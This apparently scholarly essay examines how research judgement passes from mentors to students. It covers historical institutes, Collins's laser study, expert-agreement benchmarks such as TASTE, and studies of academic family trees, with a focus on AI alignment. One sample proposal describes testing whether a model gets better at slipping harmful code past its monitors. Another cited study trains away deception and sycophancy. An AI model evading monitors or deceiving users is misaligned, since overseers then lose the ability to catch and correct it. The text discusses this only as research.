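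The control group makes this better evidence than a set of success stories, but Hollingsworth's team, like Morrell, drew up their list of features from organisations whose records they already knew. Knowing that an institute has several Nobel laureates makes it easy to see strategic vision in its director. In an independent test, people would rate organisations on these features without knowing their results, or rate young organisations and later check how they had performed.

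### The Rockefeller Institute

Hollingsworth (2004), in *Institutionalizing Excellence in Biomedical Research*, credits the small Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research in New York, later Rockefeller University, with more major biomedical discoveries in the twentieth century than any other organisation. By his count, it made more than all the Kaiser Wilhelm and Max Planck institutes in Germany combined.

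The Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research began in 1901 with money from the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. His adviser Frederick Gates had argued in 1897 that medicine could not become a science while doctors did research only in time taken from private practice. The scientific advisers expected to attach the institute to a university, but Gates and the Rockefellers insisted on independence. The institute's scientists could therefore do research full time, without teaching or treating private patients. Most universities had departments for each discipline, but the institute's first director, Simon Flexner, did not organise it that way.

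Flexner had trouble recruiting. Senior professors thought the institute risky and would not give up permanent positions for it. The press was hostile to the Rockefellers, and people often warned young scientists to stay away. Peyton Rous, who later won a Nobel Prize for work at the institute, at first feared he would not be free to choose his own research. So Flexner hired outsiders, and contemporaries called the early staff a "motley group". His recruits included Alexis Carrel from France, Karl Landsteiner from Austria and Hideyo Noguchi from Japan. Several were Jewish, at a time when antisemitism was strong.

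Hollingsworth argues that this was an advantage, because people who had lived and worked in several cultures and fields were better at combining ideas. Another possible explanation is that prejudice and snobbery kept able scientists out of established universities, so an institute willing to hire them could get exceptional people whom its rivals had overlooked. Its record would then owe more to selection than to the mixing of cultures. A young field might therefore benefit from bringing different backgrounds together if Hollingsworth is right, or from looking for able people whom others undervalue if selection is the better explanation.

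Before the institute had discovered anything, its founders had settled on independence and Flexner had done without departments, so these features cannot have been rewards for success. But generous funding also came first, so we cannot separate its effect from theirs in this case. Once the institute was famous, its reputation must have helped it attract money and good scientists, so the later discoveries partly followed from the earlier ones. The evidence on leadership is weaker, because Hollingsworth says that some later heads fell short of Flexner's standard, yet the institute kept its lead over the century as a whole.

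### Small groups and flexible money

Heinze and colleagues looked for similar patterns in small groups. They asked experts in nanotechnology and human genetics to name highly creative work, and 185 experts made more than 400 nominations. They combined these with lists of prizewinners and chose twenty groups for case studies, half in Europe and half in the United States. They then interviewed the groups' leaders and people who knew the work.

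The groups were small when they did their best-known work, typically six to eight people including students, and sometimes only two or three. Heinze and colleagues judged that small size strongly influenced the achievement in fifteen cases and had some influence in four more. A leader with few people to manage could still work in the laboratory and talk to everyone. The groups also had access to a wide range of expertise and equipment in the surrounding organisation, so they could test ideas quickly and abandon unpromising ones. Half of the achievements came from research by junior scientists whose leaders had given them freedom.

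Funding that leaders could spend flexibly was also important. Core funding from the institution mattered a great deal in eight cases and somewhat in seven others. Leaders complained that grant agencies wanted predictable results and favoured applicants who had already published in the same area. One said that a scientist who changes fields needs about five years to build enough credibility to win grants.

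Heinze and colleagues accept that they cannot separate these conditions from the scientists' talent. They describe the conditions as necessary but not sufficient for creative work. Studying only successes can reveal a necessary condition, because every success must have it, but small group size was not influential in every one of the twenty cases. Junior scientists usually lead small groups, so group size may partly reflect the leader's age.

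Several of the groups grew a good deal after their achievement, so a survey that measured them later would have found them larger and might have wrongly concluded that size helps. It is also hard to show that the growth did harm, because a group chosen for one exceptional result will usually produce something less exceptional next, whether or not it has grown.

Better evidence on size comes from a 1979 UNESCO study of more than 1,200 research groups in six countries, whose results Heinze and colleagues summarise. Performance per person fell markedly once a group had more than about four to six members, especially in university natural science. Larger groups could match smaller ones if they had a coherent programme and a leader who spent much of their time on research. Liebig's much larger laboratory fits that exception, but it was mainly extending an established line of analysis rather than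 finding a new one.

### Whether a new field needs posts of its own

Jappe and Heinze's four most detailed university case studies suggest that a field can begin without any posts reserved for it. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, the physicist Paul Hansma started working on the scanning tunnelling microscope in 1983. The university made no commitment to the subject. It hired talented people and expected them to change topics when they saw an opportunity. Before the microscope existed, Hansma already had a secure position and a National Science Foundation grant, which began in 1973 and which the foundation extended four times.

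Munich shows what can happen without enough independent positions. Binnig had an excellent IBM laboratory there, but as an honorary professor he could not supervise the second thesis that qualified people to become professors. Wolfgang Heckl worked with him and won a prize for his thesis in 1993. The physics faculty, which had 42 professors in 1988 and was shrinking, had no place for him. He took a position in crystallography, where most of the senior professors thought his methods had little to do with their subject, and he had to pay for his group entirely from outside grants. Experimental psychologists who held chairs of philosophy in Germany had a similar difficulty with the philosophers, more than a hundred of whom signed a declaration in 1913 against giving such chairs to experimental psychologists.

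An independent position is not enough to keep a field going if funding is short-term. At the University of California, Los Angeles, four professors began working together on fullerenes in 1990. One of them, Robert Whetten, had become an assistant professor by the age of 26. He spent heavily, hoping to win grants later, and by 1993 had large debts to the university. He then left for a post whose terms allowed him to pay them off. Another of the four had already gone to Zürich, a third changed fields, and the university's output on fullerenes fell sharply.

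Posts intended for a field came later and mainly helped it to last. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg entered fullerene research only in 1995, when it appointed Andreas Hirsch, who had learned the subject in Santa Barbara. After a wave of retirements in the mid-2000s, the university appointed ten professors with related specialities, and by 2012 Hirsch was directing a centre of fifteen research groups. The subject was already well established when the university made those ten appointments, so they were a much safer decision than they would have been in 1986.

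A young field therefore seems to first need secure positions whose holders are free to move into it, and only later positions that carry its name. This matters particularly for alignment, because many of its researchers work for companies. In the cases Heinze and colleagues studied, industrial laboratories were good places for creative research because they gave junior scientists stable jobs, core funding and considerable freedom. Four of the twenty groups had made their reputations in one. Companies later cut back such laboratories as markets and strategies changed, and only one of the four groups was still in industry by the time of the interviews.

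## Interviews and laboratory observation: what teachers pass on

A secure position lets an experienced researcher stay in a new field and take students, but it does not explain what the students learn from that researcher beyond the facts they could find in a textbook. Some sociologists have studied this by asking eminent scientists what they had learned from their teachers. Another followed a single laboratory skill as it spread, to see what a new group needed to acquire it.

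### What Nobel laureates remembered

Harriet Zuckerman's *Scientific Elite* (1977) traces the careers of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes between 1907 and 1972 for research done in the United States. Zuckerman, a sociologist, interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates who were living in the country at the time. Of the 92 laureates in her study, 48 had worked as students or junior colleagues under someone who also won a Nobel Prize.

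Merton drew on these interviews for *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). Nearly all the laureates stressed finding problems as well as solving them. They thought a taste for fundamental problems mattered most in their work, and they typically said they had acquired it while training in a stimulating laboratory. One credited an eminent chemist with teaching him to look for important things instead of working "on endless detail". Another had learned in a European laboratory that an unimportant experiment is at least as hard as an important one.

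The laureates said much less about facts and techniques, and Merton concluded that great scientists mainly passed on their standards for significant research, including what to leave unpublished. The biologist Seymour Benzer recalled that Max Delbrück had written to Benzer's wife, asking her to tell her husband to stop writing so many papers. Benzer stopped, and he thought the advice had saved him from going "down the biochemical drain". A textbook could not have given him this advice, because it was a judgement about his work at a particular moment.

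Merton also suggested that students come to aim high when they watch an eminent scientist solve a hard problem, often after a long delay, and conclude that they could cope with such a problem too. He thought formal teaching could never demonstrate this so well. A textbook usually presents the solution without the months in which the work seemed to be going nowhere. One laureate called research "a rough game" and said it was good to have somebody around to give encouragement.

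### How far to trust their memories

Zuckerman's interviews record what successful scientists believed about their training, but not what less successful students of the same teachers believed. Those students may have heard the same advice and admired the same example. If so, the lessons the laureates remembered were not enough on their own to produce a laureate.

Selection probably explains part of the difference. According to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, most of the laureates had chosen their mentors carefully, and student and mentor had generally worked together before either won a prize. Students who could recognise a future laureate before the prize already had some of the judgement they later credited to their teacher.

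Merton reported that six American universities produced 22 per cent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 per cent of the doctoral graduates who later became laureates. A graduate of one of the six was therefore about eight times as likely to become a laureate as a graduate from elsewhere. Many future laureates studied in places where distinguished teachers were common. Similarly, a commenter on *Teaching the Unteachable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggested that in 1930 it might have been unusual to study physics at an elite university without working under a laureate.

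Memory is another problem. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins collected reasons to doubt scientists' accounts of who influenced them. One theoretical physicist had said that many people forget within six months who suggested an idea to them. Diana Crane, who relied on such accounts in her own research, conceded that scientists might over-report contacts with prestigious people and omit less prestigious ones. Collins added that the most important influences need not be the most obvious, because new ideas often come from casual acquaintances in other fields.

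These doubts apply strongly to the laureates, many of whom were recalling what had happened decades earlier. Merton trusted them as witnesses to the unfair distribution of credit because they admitted to benefiting from it. They had no similar reason to play down their teachers, and Merton noticed that they were proud of having worked with people such as Enrico Fermi and Niels Bohr. Their accounts could easily leave out a graduate student or technician who had changed their minds.

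Still, the laureates' memories are useful for some purposes. Benzer is unlikely to have invented Delbrück's letter, and when dozens of people independently stress the choice of problems, we can be fairly sure they valued it. The interviews are much weaker evidence that a teacher gave them the ability to choose problems well.

### Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge

People may also be unable to say what they learned, even if their memories are honest and accurate. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, developed this idea in books published in 1946 and 1958. Nye (2016), in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, describes the part of Polanyi's account that Thomas Kuhn took up, in which scientists work within a body of established beliefs and, as apprentices, absorb the tacit knowledge they will need later.

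Collins illustrated the idea with algebra. A teacher can state the rules for solving an equation, such as changing a term's sign when moving it to the other side. But the pupil must also know that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in print, that it may stand for a different number in the next problem, and that a capital *X* sometimes means something else. Nobody could write a complete list of such rules, and pupils pick them up by using symbols. Someone might remember who taught them to solve equations in a particular week, but it would make no sense to ask which week they learned to use symbols. Interviewers who ask scientists where their tacit knowledge came from face a similar difficulty.

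Kuhn thought Polanyi put too much weight on the individual scientist and too little on the community that decides which innovations to accept. He also gave textbooks a larger role than Polanyi did, arguing that in a mature science their worked examples show students which problems matter and how to solve them. Textbooks can do this only once the community has settled on its problems, which alignment researchers have not done.

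### Building the TEA laser

Collins wanted to observe tacit knowledge passing between people instead of asking about it in general terms, so he studied the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. In a gas laser, an electrical discharge supplies energy to a gas, which then gives off a beam of light. Physicists wanted to raise the gas pressure to get more power, but at high pressure the discharge tended to collapse into a spark-like arc instead of spreading evenly. The TEA laser avoided this by sending pulses across the tube that were too brief for an arc to form.

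A Canadian defence laboratory first operated a TEA laser in 1968 and kept it secret until early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. He asked each laboratory to name others, then checked his list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, reviewing grant applications and searching citations. These checks found no others. He visited all seven laboratories and interviewed their members, and later interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

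The laser suited the study because whether it worked was a clear test of whether a group had learned the skill. It was also fairly small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

None of the scientists Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful groups had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he traced involved someone moving for an extended period. The source also had to have built a working laser. Twice, people told Collins of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one work.

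In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins later explained one common failure. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor to supply its pulse. Builders working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench and ran a long wire from it to the top electrode. The laser would not work because the long wire had too much inductance, which slows changes in electric current. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor mounted close to the electrode on a metal frame. The diagram was correct, but it did not show that the length of the wire mattered.

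Some of the written and spoken advice was misleading. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

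Personal contact did not guarantee success either. Groups often failed after a visit and had to visit or call again, because the people who had built the lasers did not fully understand them. One builder had four contradictory theories of how they worked. Another British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to operate and gave up.

### What the laser study can show

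Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove the work had been done, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The British universities were competing with one another, and some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else. The failure of written instructions therefore does not show that good instructions were impossible to write.

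Collins accepted that his case was unusually favourable to his argument. The field was new, so few scientists had learned the relevant skills as students, and the experimental work made those skills easy to see. He studied only a few laboratories and did not report how often groups succeeded with and without contact. A group could also have reinvented the laser, and two other laboratories were at most six months behind the Canadians on the more complex version. The study shows that published accounts can leave out something essential without writers or readers noticing. It gives little indication of how often this happens in theoretical work, although Collins believed his argument applied there too.

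Collins's interviews also provide a rare check on what scientists say about themselves. Nearly everyone first told him that their laboratory was open for anybody to look around. Some admitted that they held information back, but only when he asked detailed technical questions. If he had accepted their first answers, he would have described a much more generous community than he found.

Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), examined attempts to repeat Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. Physicists took years to match results that were about twenty years old. Collins again found that personal contact was important, partly because it affected whether scientists trusted one another's results. But he also suggested that a small addition to published reports would make experiments easier to repeat, so some tacit knowledge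 is knowledge that nobody has yet thought to write down.

### Olesko's criticism and Servos's answer

This helps with Olesko's objection that appeals to tacit knowledge can hide what needs explaining. That danger is real when a school's success is the only evidence that it passed on any tacit knowledge. Servos feared that historians who had stopped crediting discoveries to heroic genius were replacing one mystery with another. He added that students do not always learn what their teachers mean to teach, so a teacher's own account of the lessons cannot establish what the students learned.

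Collins's study answers the objection in one case, because he identified a piece of missing knowledge and explained why the laser did not work without it. After that, anyone could state it in a sentence: the wire must be short. But historians have rarely been able to examine research taste in this way.

Zuckerman's laureates broadly agree with Servos that guidance about problems and the enthusiasm to persevere matter more than technique. Collins's laboratories seem to contradict this, since technique was decisive for them, but the two methods were bound to find different things. Collins studied people who had already chosen their problem, so he could not have observed anyone learning to choose one. The laureates had used their techniques for decades and may no longer have thought of them as something they had to learn. Servos's estimate of how much technique matters relative to the rest therefore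 remains a guess, as he presented it.

He gave James Watson's *Molecular Biology of the Gene* and Richard Feynman's *Lectures on Physics* as examples of textbooks that might stand in for a teacher. But he thought few scientists could write such books, while many more could inspire the students who worked beside them. A field with few mentors therefore cannot count on getting such a book.

### What alignment researchers have written about taste

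Several alignment researchers have tried to put their judgement into writing. The page on research taste edited by Raemon and colleagues links to eight posts, five of them presented as personal accounts. Paul Christiano describes his research methodology, Neel Nanda explains how he formed his views about AI safety, and Ethan Perez explains how he selects alignment projects. Mark Xu offers a personal perspective on theoretical research, and Thomas Kwa shares a research journal. Perez also gives tips for empirical work in a separate post.

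Posts of this kind have the same limitation as the laureates' interviews. A newcomer can learn from them what a respected researcher does, or believes he does, but people seldom ask researchers with the same habits and poor results to explain their methods. To show that Perez's way of selecting projects works, someone would have to compare newcomers who used it with similar newcomers who did not, and judge whose projects turned out better, which is especially hard in alignment.

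A journal is somewhat better evidence than a later account, because the researcher records decisions before knowing how they will turn out. Tests of judgement such as TASTE have the same advantage. Accounts can also become outdated. Several years before his team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, Nanda described how he formed his views. His way of forming views may still be sound, but a student who just adopted his views could now be working on a programme he has left.

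Written explanations of particular decisions may be more useful than general advice. When the DeepMind team stopped prioritizing sparse autoencoders, it published its experiment, its other reasons and its remaining doubts. A student can follow that reasoning and decide whether the evidence justified the change. This is close to the guidance about problems that Servos had in mind, and it can reach people who will never meet the team.

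But readers cannot ask a document about their own projects, and both Benzer's case and the laser suggest they may need to. After the early, uninformative articles on the TEA laser, one journal published unusually detailed instructions, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow them first telephoned the authors to check the measurements, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

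## Tests of research judgement

Laureates' memories and researchers' accounts of their own methods cannot show whether training improved anyone's judgement. That requires a test reliable enough that a higher score reflects better judgement. Several groups have recently built tests of research judgement, mostly to evaluate AI models. They usually had to test human experts too, and the experts' results show how hard it would be to measure what a mentor passes on.

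### How TASTE works

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test whether AI models can tell strong safety proposals from weak ones. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the team had no results to score against and used the preferences of experienced researchers as the right answers.

The test started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to questions that might have prompted them, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. This produced 45 questions with three proposals each. One proposal was to test whether an AI model gets better at slipping harmful code past its monitors if it can read records of how the monitors treated it before.

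Four of the ten researchers read each set of three proposals. Working alone, they scored every proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time alignment researcher) and recorded their confidence. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. Because the pairs never discussed the proposals with each other, Baig and colleagues could compare one researcher's preference with those of two people who had not heard that researcher's arguments.

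On the first scores, a researcher from the other pair agreed only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

Agreement across all preferences fell slightly after discussion. It rose, to 68 per cent, only among researchers who still felt strongly confident after talking. That figure is based on about 60 comparisons, so the true one could be between the mid-50s and about 80 per cent.

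For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion and where the two scores differed by at least two points. They also compared proposals written for different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers expressed a clear preference on 85 of these pairs and agreed with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time.

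The 77 per cent is therefore an estimate of how often experts agree when one of them is sure and sees a large difference. Their agreement on proposals in general was close to chance. The figure also depends heavily on a few people and proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, and agreement was about 70 per cent on the 52 pairs that did not involve the four most frequent proposals. The researchers had roughly ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the forum post by Baig and colleagues doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

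### What 60 and 77 per cent mean

Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would get about 46 right, and 95 per cent of such guessers would get between 37 and 55. Matching the experts' 77 per cent means getting about 71 right. The best AI model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, or about 55 pairs, which is at the upper end of the range for guessing. The sampling error is about ten points either way for the model, so its underlying rate could be 50 or 70 per cent, and about nine points for the experts. The true errors are somewhat larger, because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

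Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, whose scores ran from 41 to 60 per cent. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would probably have scored about 60 per cent and the worst about 40. The main sign that Fable 5 did more than guess is that its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer. The gain was the same when it scored proposals one at a time, but both tests used the same pairs.

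The evidence that the researchers outperform the model is also weaker than it looks. On the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62 per cent and the researchers about 70, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Newer models did not consistently score higher on TASTE than older ones. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56 per cent. Either progress in other abilities has not improved research judgement, or TASTE does not measure it well.

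A known bias can push a model's agreement with researchers below chance. The instructions told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models weighted this heavily. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 31 per cent of the time when it could see the question and 47 per cent when it could not.

Sampling error would also make it hard for a training programme to measure its own fellows' improvement. To show reliably that their agreement with experts had risen from 60 to 70 per cent, the programme would need about 350 independent judgements before training and another 350 afterwards. It could collect that many by pooling a whole cohort's judgements, but tracking one fellow's progress would require a much longer test.

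### How far other reviewers agree

Experts in older and larger fields also disagree. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who were running the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, but each rejected more than three-quarters of its papers, so they were bound to agree on many rejections. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 57 per cent, compared with about 77 per cent if it had chosen at random. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the second committee rejected 51 per cent of the papers that the first had accepted.

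Grant reviewers are in a position closer to a mentor's, because they judge work that nobody has done yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. But all 25 had eventually won funding, and reviewers find it harder to agree when every application is fairly good. The same problem may have lowered agreement in TASTE, since the AI system wrote 80 proposals for each question and kept only three.

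Pier and colleagues had also studied discussion, in *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017). After discussion, reviewers on the same panel agreed more, but different panels agreed less with each other. That fits the slight fall in agreement between the pairs in TASTE. It also suggests that members of a research school, who talk to each other every day, could come to share a taste through discussion alone, whether or not the taste was good. An outsider might then mistake their agreement for skill.

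Reviewers' scores can be informative on average even when reviewers often disagree. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined more than 130,000 grants that the National Institutes of Health had funded. Even among applicants with similar records, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer papers. A single score is still a weak guide to a single project. Cortes and Lawrence got a more mixed result when they later followed the 2014 papers. Reviewers' scores predicted citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not among the papers the conference accepted. Reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak work than at picking out the best. Both studies relied heavily on citations as a measure of quality.

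### Problems with a score

Researchers don't have to rely on agreement when they can check the results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and human experts the same eight machine-learning tasks, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model wrote and ran the code so that programming skill did not affect the outcome. They measured how much computing time each participant needed to reach a given score, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient as that human benchmark, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.4.

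In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on ten alignment failures, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that the method closed on several public benchmarks. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

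For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods. All had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had published on one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average over six researchers' methods, and the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents made their progress by testing ideas and revising them, which the researchers could not do. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored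 well by luck, while the researchers had about four ideas per failure.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well. An experienced researcher's taste in where to begin seems to have added little when agents could test many ideas and see a score for each. Liebig's apparatus had put his students in a similar position.

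### Why choosing a problem is different

Before the agents started work, people had made most of the choices that require taste. They had decided that deception and sycophancy matter, worked out how to recognise them and built benchmarks that roughly capture them. Chen and colleagues picked their ten failures partly because those benchmarks existed. They point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so an agent that improves by watching its score has no score to use. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) makes the same point about automating safety research in general, arguing that people must still decide which scores are worth raising, and why.

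Some evidence from another field suggests that a researcher can have one of these abilities without the other. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. The test was narrow because it covered only one scholar, and somebody still had to judge which questions were better.

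Sparse autoencoders show why the difference between improving a method and judging its value matters for alignment. Researchers could measure how well an autoencoder reconstructed a model's internal activity, and they steadily improved the reconstruction. Deciding whether the method would help make AI systems safe was harder, and they had no score that could settle it. An agent told to improve reconstruction could have done excellent work on a project that the field was about to give up.

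### Whether the experts are right

The most serious weakness of TASTE is that its right answers are expert opinions, and nobody yet knows how good those opinions are. A model that scored 77 per cent would have learned to agree with ten researchers, none of whom had more than four years of experience. If those researchers shared a mistaken belief about which techniques will still work on more capable systems, the model would get a high score for sharing it.

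In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues explain why agreement may be poor protection against such mistakes. Researchers share systematic biases, and research projects share assumptions and methods, so their errors tend to be correlated. On tasks that are hard to check, those errors can go unnoticed whether people or AI agents do the work. Ten experts who agree may therefore provide much less evidence than ten whose errors were independent.

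Scoring research judgement against later events is also an incomplete test, because it rewards models for predicting fashionable mistakes. *TastyBench*, which relied on citations, has this problem, and so does *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what research communities published in 2026. The models in *IdeaTaste* fell well short of the human communities. But by the same measure, a model would have scored well in early 2024 by proposing a lot of work on sparse autoencoders.

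Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify 129 disagreements between experts, based on transcripts of their discussions. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion could correct. In 23 per cent, the two researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21 per cent, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Discussion can reveal these differences, but it cannot show whose expectations are correct.

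Someone could test part of this by carrying out the proposals, including those the experts rejected. At the fellowship's usual scale of two people for four months, all 50 would take about 33 person-years, though AI agents could now do some of the work. For proposals that aim to improve a measurable behaviour, the results would show fairly quickly whether the experts had chosen well. Many others concern AI systems that do not exist yet, and an expert would again have to judge how much their results mattered.

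## Academic family trees and matched mentors

Existing tests of research judgement are too imprecise to show how much a student gained from a mentor, so most quantitative studies of mentoring look at careers instead. Researchers use academic family trees, which record who trained whom, to test whether certain kinds of mentor train students who later do well. Because the trees cover hundreds of thousands of people, they include many students who left research or had ordinary careers, whom historians and interviewers mostly missed.

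Most of the evidence comes from two databases, both built from entries by volunteers. The Mathematics Genealogy Project began as a record of doctorates in mathematics and now covers neighbouring fields. The Academic Family Tree began in neuroscience and holds 743,176 training relationships across 112 fields, according to *A dataset of mentorship in science with semantic and demographic estimations* (Ke, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Ke and colleagues warn that the people in it may not be typical of scientists. Several studies rely on this tree, so if it favours a certain kind of career, they all share that bias.

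### Prolific and less prolific mentors

Malmgren, Ottino and Nunes Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, asked whether mathematicians who train many students have students who also train many. They counted the students trained by each of 7,259 mathematicians who earned doctorates between 1900 and 1960. Mathematicians who published more also trained more students, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences trained far more than other mathematicians did.

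Malmgren and colleagues tested whether mentors influenced their protégés' fecundity, the number of students those protégés went on to train, by comparing the real family tree of mathematicians with random trees in which mentors had no influence. They built the random trees using a branching process, a model of a family in which the number of children a person has does not depend on how many the parent had. A computer repeatedly picked two mathematicians who had graduated in the same year and swapped their mentors. The swaps changed who mentored whom, but every mentor kept the same number of students, graduating in the same years, and every student still trained the same number of people. In a stricter version, the computer swapped two students only if their mentors had also graduated in the same year. They made 1,000 random trees of each kind.

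In the real tree, protégés of mentors who trained fewer than three students trained 37 per cent more students than expected. Among protégés of mentors who trained ten or more, those who graduated in the first third of the mentor's career trained 29 per cent more students than expected, and those who graduated in the last third trained 31 per cent fewer.

The growth of mathematics can't explain the difference between early and late protégés, because the computer only swapped people who graduated in the same year. Prolific mentors may have had less time for each student as their commitments grew. Malmgren and colleagues also suggest that students who hoped to train many others may have sought out these mentors early in the mentors' careers, in which case the mentors' teaching need not have changed.

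The 37 per cent result is more surprising, since one might expect the students of mentors who trained hardly anyone to train few people themselves. Such mentors may have given each student more attention. Part of the result could also come from how volunteers build the database. Someone who traces a lineage backwards will enter an obscure mentor because one of his students trained many others, but is more likely to miss an equally obscure mentor whose only student trained nobody.

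### Young mentors and old ones

More recent evidence from American universities also favours younger mentors. Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, compared 250,838 people who earned doctorates at 312 universities between 2006 and 2019. They classed advisers as early-career if they had earned their own doctorates less than ten years before, and late-career if more than twenty years before. They matched students on traits such as year of entry, earlier publications and the university's rank.

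Students of late-career advisers published less during their doctorates than students of early-career advisers, by about 6 per cent of the average output in their field. Their papers also received fewer citations, by about a quarter of the field's average. Students of early-career advisers had 16 per cent better odds of a faculty post in the United States within five years than students of mid-career advisers, and about 28 per cent better odds than students of late-career advisers.

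Late-career advisers had some advantages. Their students' papers scored slightly higher on disruption, a measure of how far a paper displaces the earlier work it builds on, but the difference disappeared once Hong and colleagues adjusted for the advisers' own scores. In most fields, their students were also more likely to keep working with the adviser's collaborators after graduating. Hong and colleagues conclude that senior advisers help students into higher-ranked universities, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes from a few combinations of field and university rank, none involving the top tenth of universities, and some of the differences are barely statistically significant.

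The results differ in the life sciences. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) covers 18,856 researchers, most of them neuroscientists, who each trained under a doctoral mentor and then a postdoctoral mentor. Those with older postdoctoral mentors were slightly more likely to stay in research, while the age of the doctoral mentor made no difference. Liénard and colleagues suggest that an established mentor may have more money, experience and contacts, and that the best kind of mentor may depend on the job market.

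The American results are a poor guide to fields that lack an older generation of scientists. The young advisers in that study had already won faculty posts at research universities, and their own advisers were usually experienced scientists. Most alignment mentors are new to their field, so the results are less encouraging for alignment than they may seem.

### Learning from two mentors

Liénard and colleagues mainly studied how well a trainee combined the expertise of both mentors. They judged how close two researchers' work was by how similar the words in their abstracts were, leaving out papers the two had written together. They counted a trainee as having stayed in research if he or she later trained at least one person, which about 40 per cent did.

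Trainees were more likely to stay in academia if their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors did dissimilar work and their own work resembled that of both, which Liénard and colleagues call intellectual synthesis. The evidence for this weakened when they put all the factors into one statistical model. Having dissimilar mentors and doing work close to the postdoctoral mentor's still predicted staying, but similarity to the doctoral mentor did not improve the predictions, so they dropped it from the model.

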